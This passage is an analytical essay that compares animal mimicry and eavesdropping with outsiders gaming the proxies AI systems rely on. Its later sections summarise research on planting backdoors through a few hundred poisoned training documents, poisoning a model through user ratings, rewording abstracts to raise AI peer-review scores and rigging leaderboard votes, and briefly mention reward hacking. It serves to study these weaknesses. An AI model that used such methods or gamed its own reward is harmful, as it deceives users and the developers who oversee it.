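These models assume that running faster has no drawback, that population sizes never change, and that there is only one predator and one prey species. But McLean and colleagues suggest that relative numbers should matter in parasitism and mimicry too, and their comparison also applies to these cases if one counts lost offspring as well as deaths.

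A sexually deceptive orchid depends on deceiving males for nearly all its seeds, but many males never meet one. A common cuckoo chick dies if its hosts reject it, while hosts that raise it lose one brood and most of their neighbours lose none. In both cases the exploiter has more at stake and is also rarer, so both principles predict that the victim lags. The principles conflict for fireflies, because a male can lose his life but hunting females may be much rarer than males. For warning colours, the life–dinner principle favours the mimic, because the predator it deceives only misses a meal.

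All this concerns how hard selection pushes. It doesn't say what change, if any, will be available to the victim.

### Crickets that stopped singing

Exploiters can benefit from a signal without copying it, which biologists call *eavesdropping*. The best-documented evolutionary response to eavesdropping comes from the Pacific field cricket, *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. Males sing by rubbing their wings together, and the song leads females to them and, in Hawaii, a fly as well.

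The fly, *Ormia ochracea*, comes from North America and reached Hawaii sometime before 1989. Hawaii is the only place where the two species live together. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* describes how the female fly homes in on a singing male and leaves larvae that burrow into him and feed on his tissues. The larvae emerge about ten days later, and the attack is fatal.

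In 2003, researchers noticed silent male crickets on the island of Kauai. Marlene Zuk, John Rotenberry and Robin Tinghitella reported in 2006 that more than 90% of the island's males had lost the ability to sing in fewer than 20 generations. *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation* gives a rate of three or four generations a year, so 20 generations would take about five to seven years. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* says the rise in silent males took 20 to 30 generations, which is still very fast.

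The change was so quick partly because it was genetically simple. A variant that behaves like a single gene on the X chromosome removes the sound-producing structures from a male's wings, leaving them much like a female's. Researchers call these males *flatwings*. Strong selection could not remove the song until a suitable mutation arose. According to *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation*, the fly had lived alongside the crickets on Kauai for over a decade before flatwings appeared.

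Silence hides a male from the fly, but it also takes away his main means of attracting females, courting them and challenging rivals. In field experiments, Zuk and her co-authors found that flatwings were especially drawn to recorded song, which suggests that they wait near the few males that still sing and intercept approaching females. That can work only while some males sing. Every male in the Kauai population is now silent, so pairs there must meet in some other way.

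The females' leniency also helped. *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* describes Hawaiian females as much less demanding about mating than females from Australia or elsewhere in the Pacific. The first individuals to abandon a signal usually do badly, which may also keep wasps from escaping exploitation by orchids, but some Hawaiian females accepted the first flatwings.

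There is a strong case that the fly silenced the crickets, since it finds its victims by their song and flatwings appear only where it lives. Flatwings turned up on Oahu two years after the Kauai discovery and on the Big Island after five, but nobody has found them outside Hawaii.

At least four new kinds of male have appeared since the silent ones, which researchers call purring, rattling, curlywing and smallwing. All four sing more quietly than the original males, which helps hide them from the fly. *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets* dates the spread of Hawaii's various mutant wings to the past 25 years.

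Purring appears to have evolved because it protects males from the fly while still attracting females (Broder, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022, *Behavioral responses of a parasitoid fly to rapidly evolving host signals*). If so, the crickets now court with a signal that is harder for the fly to detect, but this protection may not last. The fly has no other known host in Hawaii, so flies that can find purring males should leave more offspring than flies that can't.

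Unlike a signal copied by mimics, the crickets' song never became misleading. A female that followed it still found a male of her own species. The harm fell on the honest senders, the singing males, and they changed in response. Because mimicry harms receivers directly, it gives them a reason to become choosier, which eavesdropping does not.

### Drongos that change their alarm

Sometimes the exploiter keeps changing the signal. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, follows other animals such as pied babblers and meerkats as they forage. It often gives a true alarm when a predator approaches, but at other times it gives a false alarm and takes the food that its neighbours drop as they flee.

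An animal that hears the same false alarm repeatedly should stop responding to it. In *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* (2014), Tom Flower, Matthew Gribble and Amanda Ridley described how drongos in the Kalahari Desert avoid this problem. Drongos give their own alarm calls and also imitate those of many other species, including the species they steal from. When they tried repeatedly to steal from the same target, they often changed the type of call.

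To test whether changing the alarm helps the drongo, the researchers played alarms to pied babblers. The babblers' response weakened when they heard the same alarm three times, but not when the third alarm was of a different type. Varying its calls therefore protects the drongo from negative frequency dependence, in which a false call becomes less effective the more it is used.

A rule such as "change the call if the last one failed" would be enough to produce this behaviour. A bronze-cuckoo chick does something similar when it keeps whatever call brings food.

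The babblers still respond to some drongo alarms because, as with the capuchins' alarms, missing a true one can be fatal, while fleeing from a false one means losing only a piece of food.

Unlike most exploiters, the drongo also sends honest signals. If it gave too few true alarms, its neighbours would do better to ignore it, and it would lose the food it gets when they respond. An orchid can't lose credibility by sending too few honest signals, because those come from female insects.

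### Which signals settle and which keep changing?

The proxy treadmill has three hallmarks: instability, escalation (more of the same proxy) and elaboration (a modified or additional proxy). The table applies them to the signal or to the receiver's use of it. A change in the exploiter alone doesn't count as a full round, because the signaller or receiver must also respond.

| System | Outcome so far | Instability | Escalation | Elaboration |
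|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually deceptive orchids | Males still respond, and no change in the females' scent is known | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Predatory fireflies | Courtship by flashes continues, with longer dark intervals where more *Photuris* species live | Possible | Not shown | Possible, in the timing of flashes |
| Warning colours | Models and mimics coexist, and predators still keep away | Little | Not shown | Not shown |
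| Common cuckoo chicks and reed warblers | Hosts still feed a chick that calls faster than a brood | Not shown | By the cuckoo only | Not shown |
| Bronze-cuckoo chicks and their hosts | Some hosts reject chicks, and the cuckoos have come to resemble host young | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Cuckoo finch and prinia eggs | Host eggs evolve away from the parasite's copies | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Hawaiian crickets and the fly | Song lost on Kauai, with quieter songs elsewhere | Yes | No, the reverse | Yes, through new songs |
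| Drongos and their victims | False alarms keep working because the drongo varies them | Within a lifetime | Not shown | By the drongo only |

The cuckoo finch and the bronze-cuckoos give the best evidence of repeated rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation. In both cases, parasite and host have each changed in ways that affect whether the host can tell the parasite from its own young. The crickets have been through one clear round, and a second would begin if the fly learned or evolved to follow the quieter songs. Warning colours look the most settled. Sexually deceptive orchids may be equally settled, though this could be the result of an earlier arms race that ended with male pollinators that no longer discriminate.

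The table contains no escalation of the kind seen between embryos and mothers, in which one side produces more of a hormone and the other requires more. The cuckoo's rapid calling comes closest, but reed warblers have not responded by demanding faster calls from every brood. This may be a general difference between inside cheats and outside exploiters. If all the senders are real suitors of varying quality, a choosy female can demand a redder or larger version of the same signal. Demanding more is less useful against a mimic, which may be able to supply it, and it helps an eavesdropper, because a louder song is easier to follow. Honest senders and receivers gain more from a difference that the outsider cannot copy or hear, so elaboration is more likely than escalation.

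That explanation is only a conjecture from eight systems, and biologists chose to study them partly because they are striking.

The settled cases also need explaining, because we might expect a receiver to abandon a signal that has become uninformative. John and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. Selection on the receiver may be too weak to matter. A poor signal can also be worth using if better information is hard to get.

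Another reason is that whoever changes first may be worse off. A peahen that preferred small tails would have small-tailed sons, which other peahens would reject. John and colleagues compare this with Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. Hawaiian crickets escaped a similar trap because enough females accepted silent males.

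A system that looks stable may be changing too slowly for anyone to notice. John and colleagues warn that an equilibrium can be temporary, and that theories that assume one can leave out the most interesting behaviour. Biologists have watched most of these contests for no more than a few decades. If flatwings had taken another fifty years to appear, the table would have listed the crickets as a species that kept singing despite the fly.

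### Does trusting a signal breed its mimics?

Braganza and colleagues classify exploitation by outsiders as an open failure, one whose cause lies outside the optimization that uses the proxy. Their main example is publishing, and they do not think universities' pursuit of journal prestige is what lets publishers profit from it.

The label fits mimics badly, because the failure they cause is closed by the usual definition. A harmless insect with wasp-like stripes survives because birds avoid stripes. If birds ignored them, the stripes would only make the insect easier to see, and selection would remove them. Birds' reliance on the signal therefore selects for mimics, which make the signal less accurate.

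Lehmann and colleagues provide direct evidence for the first half of this loop. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some programs evolved into predators that ate others. Half the prey were poisonous, a quarter were safe, and a quarter were safe but could evolve to change their appearance. A predator that ate poisonous prey lost a set share of its stored food. The researchers varied that share from 1% to 100% and ran the experiment 30 times at each level.

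Predators in nearly every run evolved to avoid poisonous prey when the loss was 10% or more, but often did not when it was smaller. Potential mimics changed their appearance in all the populations, but they showed a clear preference for looking poisonous only at the loss levels where predators had evolved to keep away.

When the poison was severe, even a bad disguise was worthwhile. In some runs, predators detected the disguise 75% of the time. Compared with runs where it always worked, the share of potential mimics that looked poisonous in these runs was 28% and 39% higher at the two highest levels of poison, and 17 to 29% lower at the three levels from 10% to 40%.

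The experiment provides less evidence about the second half of the loop because the software fixed the proportions of the three kinds of prey at birth. Successful mimics therefore could not produce an ever larger share of newborns and swamp the signal.

In nature, with the stakes used earlier, mimics can multiply until only 1 in 21 of the animals with the warning colours is harmful. Beyond that point, predators do better by attacking, and the mimics lose their protection. Because predators sensibly avoid the colours until then, the signal's accuracy could fall from 100% to about 5% before it stops falling. This limit may be why warning colours seldom collapse.

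The distinction matters for remedies because relying more heavily on a proxy tends to make a closed failure worse. With mimics, the effect depends on how the receiver relies on the signal. A predator that avoids the colours more readily protects more mimics, including crude ones. If it still relies on the colours but demands a closer match, it removes the crude mimics and selects for better ones. The mimic population responds in either case, so a receiver that assumes the rate of fakes is fixed will misjudge the effect of its own policy.

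One can still call the system open by drawing its boundary narrowly around the predator and its poisonous prey, which puts the mimic outside, just as the publisher is outside the university. Braganza and colleagues accept that the choice of boundary can decide whether a system counts as open. But a narrow boundary leaves out the connection that a remedy would have to address, and it may do so in publishing too. Watve thinks editorial boards now strive for prestige more than for sound science. If universities' reliance on prestige encourages this, the publishing example is also partly closed.

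The more an exploiter's success depends on a particular receiver's response, the more that receiver's behaviour affects how many exploiters it meets. An orchid pollinated by a single wasp species depends almost entirely on that wasp's response. A predator that eats many things and only occasionally lures a firefly depends much less on the response of male fireflies, so their behaviour will have a weaker effect on how many predators they meet. The fly that finds crickets by their song does not fit this pattern. It depends heavily on the song, but the song remains an accurate guide to a mate, so the fly exploits the crickets without causing any proxy failure.

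### When copying helps

Copying a signal can be harmless to the animals or machines that use it. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) studied artificial agents that share a goal, so neither gains by deceiving the other.

Such agents have trouble starting to communicate because a listener has no reason to attend to random signals and a speaker has no reason to send signals that nobody heeds. Cope and McBurney proposed that an existing signal from the surroundings could get communication started. The listener learns to respond to this signal because it is already informative, and the speaker can then produce the same response by copying it.

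They tested this in a simulated grid where two agents had to stand on the same square to collect a resource. The agents earned 10 points for each resource and lost 0.1 at every other step. The resources sometimes gave off signals that nearby agents could detect. Agents could also send signals, but only by giving up a move. A listener could tell the direction of a signal but not who or what had sent it.

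In the first experiment, agents evolved by mutation and selection. Those that could copy the resource's signal did better, but the comparison uses only three runs per condition because the other seven failed. The second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. All ten runs succeeded in each condition.

| Signals that agents and resources had in common | Average final reward | Standard deviation between runs |
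|---|---|---|
| All | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

Agents that shared all their signals with the resources began to improve first but finished with the lowest average. Agents that shared one signal finished clearly ahead of them. They also finished ahead of agents that shared none, but results in that last group varied so much that, with only ten runs, the difference could be due to chance. Being able to copy did make success more consistent.

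Cope and McBurney attribute the poor final scores to confusion about the source of a signal. If an agent and a resource make the same sound, the listener can't tell whether it has found food or its partner. When agents shared only one signal with the resources, they used that signal much more often around the time their scores began to rise sharply, and less often once their scores had levelled out. Agents that shared every signal had no unshared signal to switch to.

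## Which AI proxies do outsiders exploit, and with what success?

Many people, unlike Cope and McBurney's cooperating agents, can gain by misleading an AI system. A company wants its product at the top of a leaderboard, a website owner wants chatbots to cite the site, and a researcher with a weak paper wants a favorable review from an AI model. Each can influence a proxy the system relies on without having helped build the system.

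AI researchers more often study a different failure, *reward hacking*, in which the AI model itself games the proxy. In a *training loop*, an AI model produces output, developers score it, and they adjust the model so that it scores higher next time. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and some ways of raising it are useless. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) mentions a copy of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever. Reward hacking is inside cheating, because the AI model is the agent whose output the developers select. The paper distinguishes it from cases where people game a metric that an algorithm uses, and only those cases involve outsiders.

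### Adversarial Goodhart

Outside manipulation of a proxy is usually called *adversarial Goodhart*, a term from a list of Goodhart effects that Scott Garrabrant drew up in 2017. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands the list and defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Three of the paper's four kinds can occur without an opponent. The regulator may select for the proxy's errors along with the goal, push the proxy to extremes where the old relationship no longer holds, or break the relationship by intervening. In the adversarial kind, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse.

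A basic regulator accepts anything whose proxy score M reaches a threshold. In the simplest case M = G + X, where G is how well a candidate serves the goal and X is the measurement error. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. About 8% of candidates pass. Their G and X both average 1.3, so half of their average score is error. An outsider who knows the rule can raise X without improving G. If he raises X by 1 for each of his candidates, 24% of them pass.

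Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two kinds. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator rewards agents for raising the proxy and they find a bad way to do it, as when people in Hanoi bred rats to collect a bounty. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has its own aims and exploits a selection the regulator will make anyway. Most outsiders belong to the second group, since the regulator didn't offer them a reward.

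Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea to systems that deal with several other parties. In one of his examples, the energy company Enron legally timed its maintenance to manipulate prices that an automated electricity market calculated. He also describes *input spoofing*, in which an opponent feeds a system false evidence, such as fake reviews, and *input filtering*, in which the opponent hides true evidence, for example by discouraging unhappy customers from writing reviews. His list also includes opponents who take over the computer a system runs on, but they aren't exploiting a proxy, because they no longer need the system to misjudge anything.

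The term "adversarial Goodhart" has a second use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply it to an AI model that actively manipulates the proxy used to train it, which would be reward hacking in the terms used here. They did not expect to see this in their experiments because their models were not capable enough.

Outsiders can influence at least five proxies that AI systems, or the people who choose between them, rely on.

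| Proxy | What it stands in for | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | What people know and how they write | Anyone who can publish on the web |
| User ratings | Whether an answer was good | Anyone who can use the product |
| An automated judge's score | The quality of a paper or essay | Whoever wrote it |
| Place on a public leaderboard | Which AI model is best | Voters, and companies that enter AI models |
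| Search and recommendation rankings | Which sources are relevant and reliable | Owners of websites and channels |

Most of the numbers for the first four come from laboratory experiments or simulations, but some recent measurements for search come from products in public use.

### Training text

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, to predict text, much of it from the public web. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to attack.

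Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 AI models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, meant to create a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish.

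They then measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the output, meaning how unpredictable each next piece of text was. An increase of 50 makes text noticeably worse. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but with 250 it did in models of every size, and the increase exceeded 200. The largest models were not protected by having been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

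Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for an AI model with 13 billion parameters. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of harmful examples also mattered more than their share in *fine-tuning*, a later stage in which developers train an AI model on examples of good answers. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor that made one model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, plausibly because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it.

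These experiments leave out two obstacles that a real outsider would face. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, but an outsider's documents would have to get past any filters the developer uses. Publishing the documents may be easier, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The backdoor would also have to survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a product. The team did not test this for backdoors planted in the first stage of training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

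Making a model produce gibberish is also a modest achievement for an attacker. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. Their result is good evidence against relying on dilution as a defence, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence of how often an outsider would succeed against a commercial developer.

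### User ratings

Developers also train AI models on people's preferences between answers, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. One user's ratings seem harmless, because that user cannot write the model's answers and the ratings of thousands of others should outweigh theirs.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a user can change what an AI model tells everyone by rating its answers. A simulated attacker gets the model to produce a false claim some of the time, then rates those answers highly. The next round of training makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, including to other people.

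In the main experiments, an AI model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2,000 rated examples, of which the attacker supplied 10%. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack, and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The figure still reached 73% when the researchers mixed 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones.

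Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is, because the false claim is already among the answer choices. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the false facts mostly did not appear. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, they appeared in only 16% of answers.

By contrast, with the standard 200 malicious examples, 60% of the AI model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained the security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to get an AI model to do more of what it already sometimes does than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, ratings are more dangerous as a way to encourage bad habits than to plant lies.

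The attack may also depend on the training method. The paper describes the effects under a second common method as comparable, but its figure for multiple-choice questions is 11%, far below the 51% and 65% in the main experiment. The researchers did not try the attack on any company's product, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine.

Ratings can also mislead without an attacker. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learned on the job from simulated shoppers. Like real customers, some of these shoppers thanked it and left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the system mistook between one and three of these farewells for successes on the first night. Its daily exam scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, because nearly everything it learned afterward came from failed attempts. The other two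 runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks, close to the average of 62 for runs that used the true outcomes.

This tiny system learned from very few examples at a time, so a large company's AI model should be less fragile. But the collapse shows that a developer who sees an AI model learn something wrong from its users cannot conclude that anybody attacked it.

### Automated judges

Journals and conferences increasingly use AI models to screen papers and assist reviewers. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, asked whether an author could get a better AI review without improving the paper. The attack changed only the wording of the abstract. The attacker did not need to know which AI model would write the review, and the attack took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a ten-page paper.

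The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised the rating on a ten-point scale by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Soundness scores also rose, which is the most worrying detail because the wording of an abstract should have almost no bearing on whether the methods are sound.

Where the first AI review had recommended rejection, the attack succeeded more than half the time. Some of this extra success could be luck, because a paper that draws an unusually harsh first review will tend to get a more favorable second one regardless of its abstract. Both reviewers were lightweight AI models, and a more capable one might be harder to sway. Whether a better score gets a bad paper published depends on how much editors trust the AI review, and Gal presents that step as a risk rather than a measured result.

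The author is an outsider to the AI model, but he belongs to peer review as one of the agents that journals select. Authors could flatter human reviewers long before anyone used AI models to review papers. An automated judge makes flattery easier, because an author can test many versions of an abstract on a similar AI model before submitting one.

Essay-grading software is an older example from real use. Thomas and Uminsky reported in 2020 that at least 22 US states used such software, which mostly measured features like sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Nonsense essays that a computer had filled with sophisticated words scored well, which shows that the software can be fooled. Students in mainland China received higher marks from one such program than from expert human graders, perhaps because they had memorised passages to reuse. Their marks are weaker evidence of exploitation,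 since a student may write long sentences and use rare words for honest reasons.

### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards influence which AI models people use and which companies investors fund, so the receivers of their signals are mostly people. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical method turns the votes into scores, assuming that a model with score a beats one with score b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

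LMArena converts these scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the votes. When many AI models have similar scores, a small increase can move one of them past several others.

Voting-based leaderboards keep AI models anonymous, which is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. In an attack they simulated using past votes, it took 696 votes to lift the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to lift the fifth-placed one.

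An attacker's main task is waiting for the right AI model to appear. The simulated attacker voted only when the model it favoured seemed to have appeared, so those two campaigns required about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts, or roughly 65 for every vote.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to rig votes. An AI model's score depends on how strong its rivals appear, so a vote between two other models can also change it. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, an attacker who exploited this could improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of new votes.

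Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, compared several strategies on about 100,000 public LMArena votes covering 55 AI models.

| Strategy | What the manipulator adds | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Up to 10,000 dishonest votes, including votes on other AI models | 20 places |
| Prompting | Up to 10,000 honest votes, all on a kind of prompt that suits the favourite | 15 places |
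| Nomination | Up to ten copies of another AI model, chosen because its presence helps the favourite | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting | Both of the above | 45 places |

Nominating another candidate can change the winner even if no voter changes their mind. Bradley–Terry rankings behave like a Borda count, an election in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins by 3 points to 2. If somebody then enters C, which B's supporters rank last and A's supporters rank between A and B, A beats B by 7 points to 6.

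Something similar already happens without anyone planning it. Fleisig and colleagues recalculated the ranking after leaving out one family of AI models at a time, and found that a family's presence could move an unrelated AI model by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these shifts, but not all.

Skewing the mix of prompts is harder to call cheating, because every vote is honest. One AI model rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added votes on Hungarian prompts. A platform could notice a sudden surge in Hungarian prompts, but adding votes on prompts that share a trait, such as creativity or mathematical content, would be less conspicuous and gave gains of up to 14 places.

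The gain of 45 places is an extreme case. Only nine AI models rose more than ten places under the combined strategy, compared with 23 under the best voting strategy. Small gains matter more in practice because moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same small gain might take about 100,000. Its coding and search rankings are closer in size to the test data, so they are easier to move. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on a live leaderboard. Their main voting results assume that the manipulator can identify the AI models.

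It can take much less to change which AI model ranks first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 ratings was enough. So the top two models were practically tied, and a couple of careless users could have decided their order by accident.

Some people outside the AI industry have a financial reason to rig LMArena's vote. Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of January* lists a betting market, with 517 traders and a volume of $266,000, that paid out based on which company had the highest LMArena score on 31 January 2026. A bettor who rigged the vote would be a true outsider, since he neither makes an AI model nor cares which is best.

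The companies that enter AI models are insiders, and critics say the rules help some of them. In a study led by the Canadian AI company Cohere, researchers objected that private testing before release and uneven sampling gave certain companies an advantage. The Decoder points out that Cohere may be one of the disadvantaged companies, and the extent of the problem is still disputed.

Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues in January 2025 that it knew of no real-world attempts to manipulate its rankings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a platform can't report attempts it doesn't notice. Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots and was adding further checks, including logins.

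### Search results and recommendations

People have manipulated online rankings for as long as rankings have been worth money. Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces for fake reviews and followers, which sellers use to move content up in search results and recommendations.

They also discuss an analysis by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, of 84,695 YouTube videos from one week in April 2019. YouTube's recommendations led viewers from an unusually wide range of channels to a video from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Chaslot took this as a sign that Russians had become skilled at manipulating the algorithm. But the video got only about 55,000 views, so even if he was right, the recommendations did not bring it a large audience. We also cannot tell from the number of recommendations whether RT gamed the algorithm or simply made something the algorithm favoured.

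Website owners can now target chatbots that search the web. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the Ballot Brief, a website about the US elections that one man built with the help of AI. Werdmuller says the site's purpose was to influence chatbots' answers. In Washington Post tests he quotes, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

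These rates are strikingly high for one person's website, and they come from products that millions of people use. But a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a correct date or a candidate's name, and the quoted figures do not show how often the site made an answer false or slanted, or whether any voter changed their mind.

It is also unclear why the chatbots cited this site. Its owner may have made it unusually likely to be cited, which would be proxy exploitation in the full sense. Or few other pages may have answered detailed questions about particular races, so that a chatbot looking for any answer ended up at the Ballot Brief. The same two explanations apply to propaganda sites aimed at chatbots. A high citation rate does not prove that such a site has exploited the ranking or changed what AI models learn in training.

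Claude had found other voter guides in the first round, which is some evidence against a simple gap. But those guides may not have covered every question, and the Post's second round may have differed in other ways.

A better test would separate questions that established guides answer well from questions they do not cover. If chatbots cite the Ballot Brief mostly on questions the guides do not cover, the guides could displace it by covering more races. If chatbots cite it just as often on questions the guides answer well, better coverage would not be enough, and the chatbots' makers would have to change how their products choose sources.

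## How far do the lessons from biology apply to AI?

A chatbot that often cites the Ballot Brief may be making a mistake, or it may be doing the best it can with the pages it finds, just as a bird may do best to avoid every insect with yellow and black stripes. Biology suggests five lessons for such cases. They come from studies of animals, so applying them to AI is inference by analogy, except where a named researcher draws the comparison.

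### Who pays when the proxy is wrong?

A predator can be right to avoid warning colours even when most of them are fake. Similarly, a journal might reasonably keep using AI reviewers that authors know how to manipulate, if the reviews save enough time and editors catch the worst errors.

A predator that gets this wrong bears the whole loss, but an AI company often doesn't. Suppose a reader gains 1 from a useful chatbot citation and loses 4 from a misleading one, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. The reader would be better off without such citations once more than 20% of them mislead. Suppose the company also gains 1 from a useful citation but loses only 0.5, through damage to its reputation, from a misleading one. It then does best to keep citing these sources until two thirds of them mislead. Between 20% and two thirds, the company benefits from the citations at its readers' expense.

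Social media has a similar problem. In a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, Robertson and colleagues argued that people instinctively attend to threatening posts, so these posts raise clicks and viewing time, which companies use as proxies for what users want. They proposed an easy-to-find button for refusing such posts. Braganza and colleagues liked the idea but noted that companies may not add the button because it would not make them money.

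When a company keeps using a proxy that outsiders can fake, we can infer only that the proxy benefits the company. Whether it also benefits users depends on how much their losses hurt the company through complaints, lawsuits or lost customers.

### Many fakes or good fakes?

Under the acceptance rule, a receiver should become stricter when fakes are more common or more harmful, even if they are no more convincing. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* makes this argument for birds. Hosts risk losing their own eggs when they try to remove a cuckoo's, and the likelihood of parasitism varies over the season and even within one breeding attempt, so hosts should defend themselves most when parasitism is most likely. A public leaderboard could likewise screen votes more strictly in the days before a betting market pays out on its ranking,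 and less strictly at other times to lose fewer honest votes.

Training text does not fit the rule so well. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them. Adding honest examples therefore doesn't protect against backdoors, as it would if the share of fakes determined success. In a further experiment, they resumed training a half-trained AI model with 6.9 billion parameters on data of which between 0.1% and 5% was poisoned. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on their share. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into each training step, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the poison has to appear in a certain number of separate steps.

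Leaderboards follow the rule more closely, because honest votes offset dishonest ones in the average, whereas clean text does little to offset a backdoor. The number of exploiters matters in both cases, but for training text it is the absolute number that matters, rather than the proportion. Because of the rare-enemy effect, a developer that seldom meets an attacker has little incentive to improve its defences, even though one attacker may be enough to cause harm.

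### When relearning makes things worse

Lotem argues that a bird can do better by never learning what its chicks look like than by learning from a cuckoo chick in its nest. A developer faces a similar choice whenever it retrains an AI model on users' ratings or newly collected web pages. The small system that learned from simulated shoppers shows the risk, since a few false successes ruined three of its five runs.

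But Lotem's argument requires the mistake to be permanent, as it is for a bird that has learned the wrong template and can't go back to an earlier one. Developers can keep the previous version of an AI model. Suppose an update with clean data adds 1 to the model's value, an update with contaminated data subtracts 20, and one update in ten is contaminated. The average update then loses 1.1, so the developer should not update the model. If the developer detects 60% of the contaminated updates and restores the old version without any loss, the average update gains 0.1.

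Protection then depends on detecting backdoors, which is hard. The AI models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally when the trigger was absent. In the experiment with the English-to-German backdoor, even a similar-looking trigger usually had no effect. Ordinary testing would therefore miss the backdoor.

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the English-to-German backdoor faded at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was later the more effective of the two. They compared only three versions, so they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

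Lotem's lesson seems to hold best for systems that learn continuously from strangers without anyone checking the results. But if a large developer never updates its AI model, the model goes out of date and exploiters get a fixed target.

### One AI model, many users

If every prinia laid the same eggs, one good forgery would work in every nest. Similarly, when many people rely on one AI model, an abstract that gets a good review from one copy of an automated reviewer will probably get one from the others.

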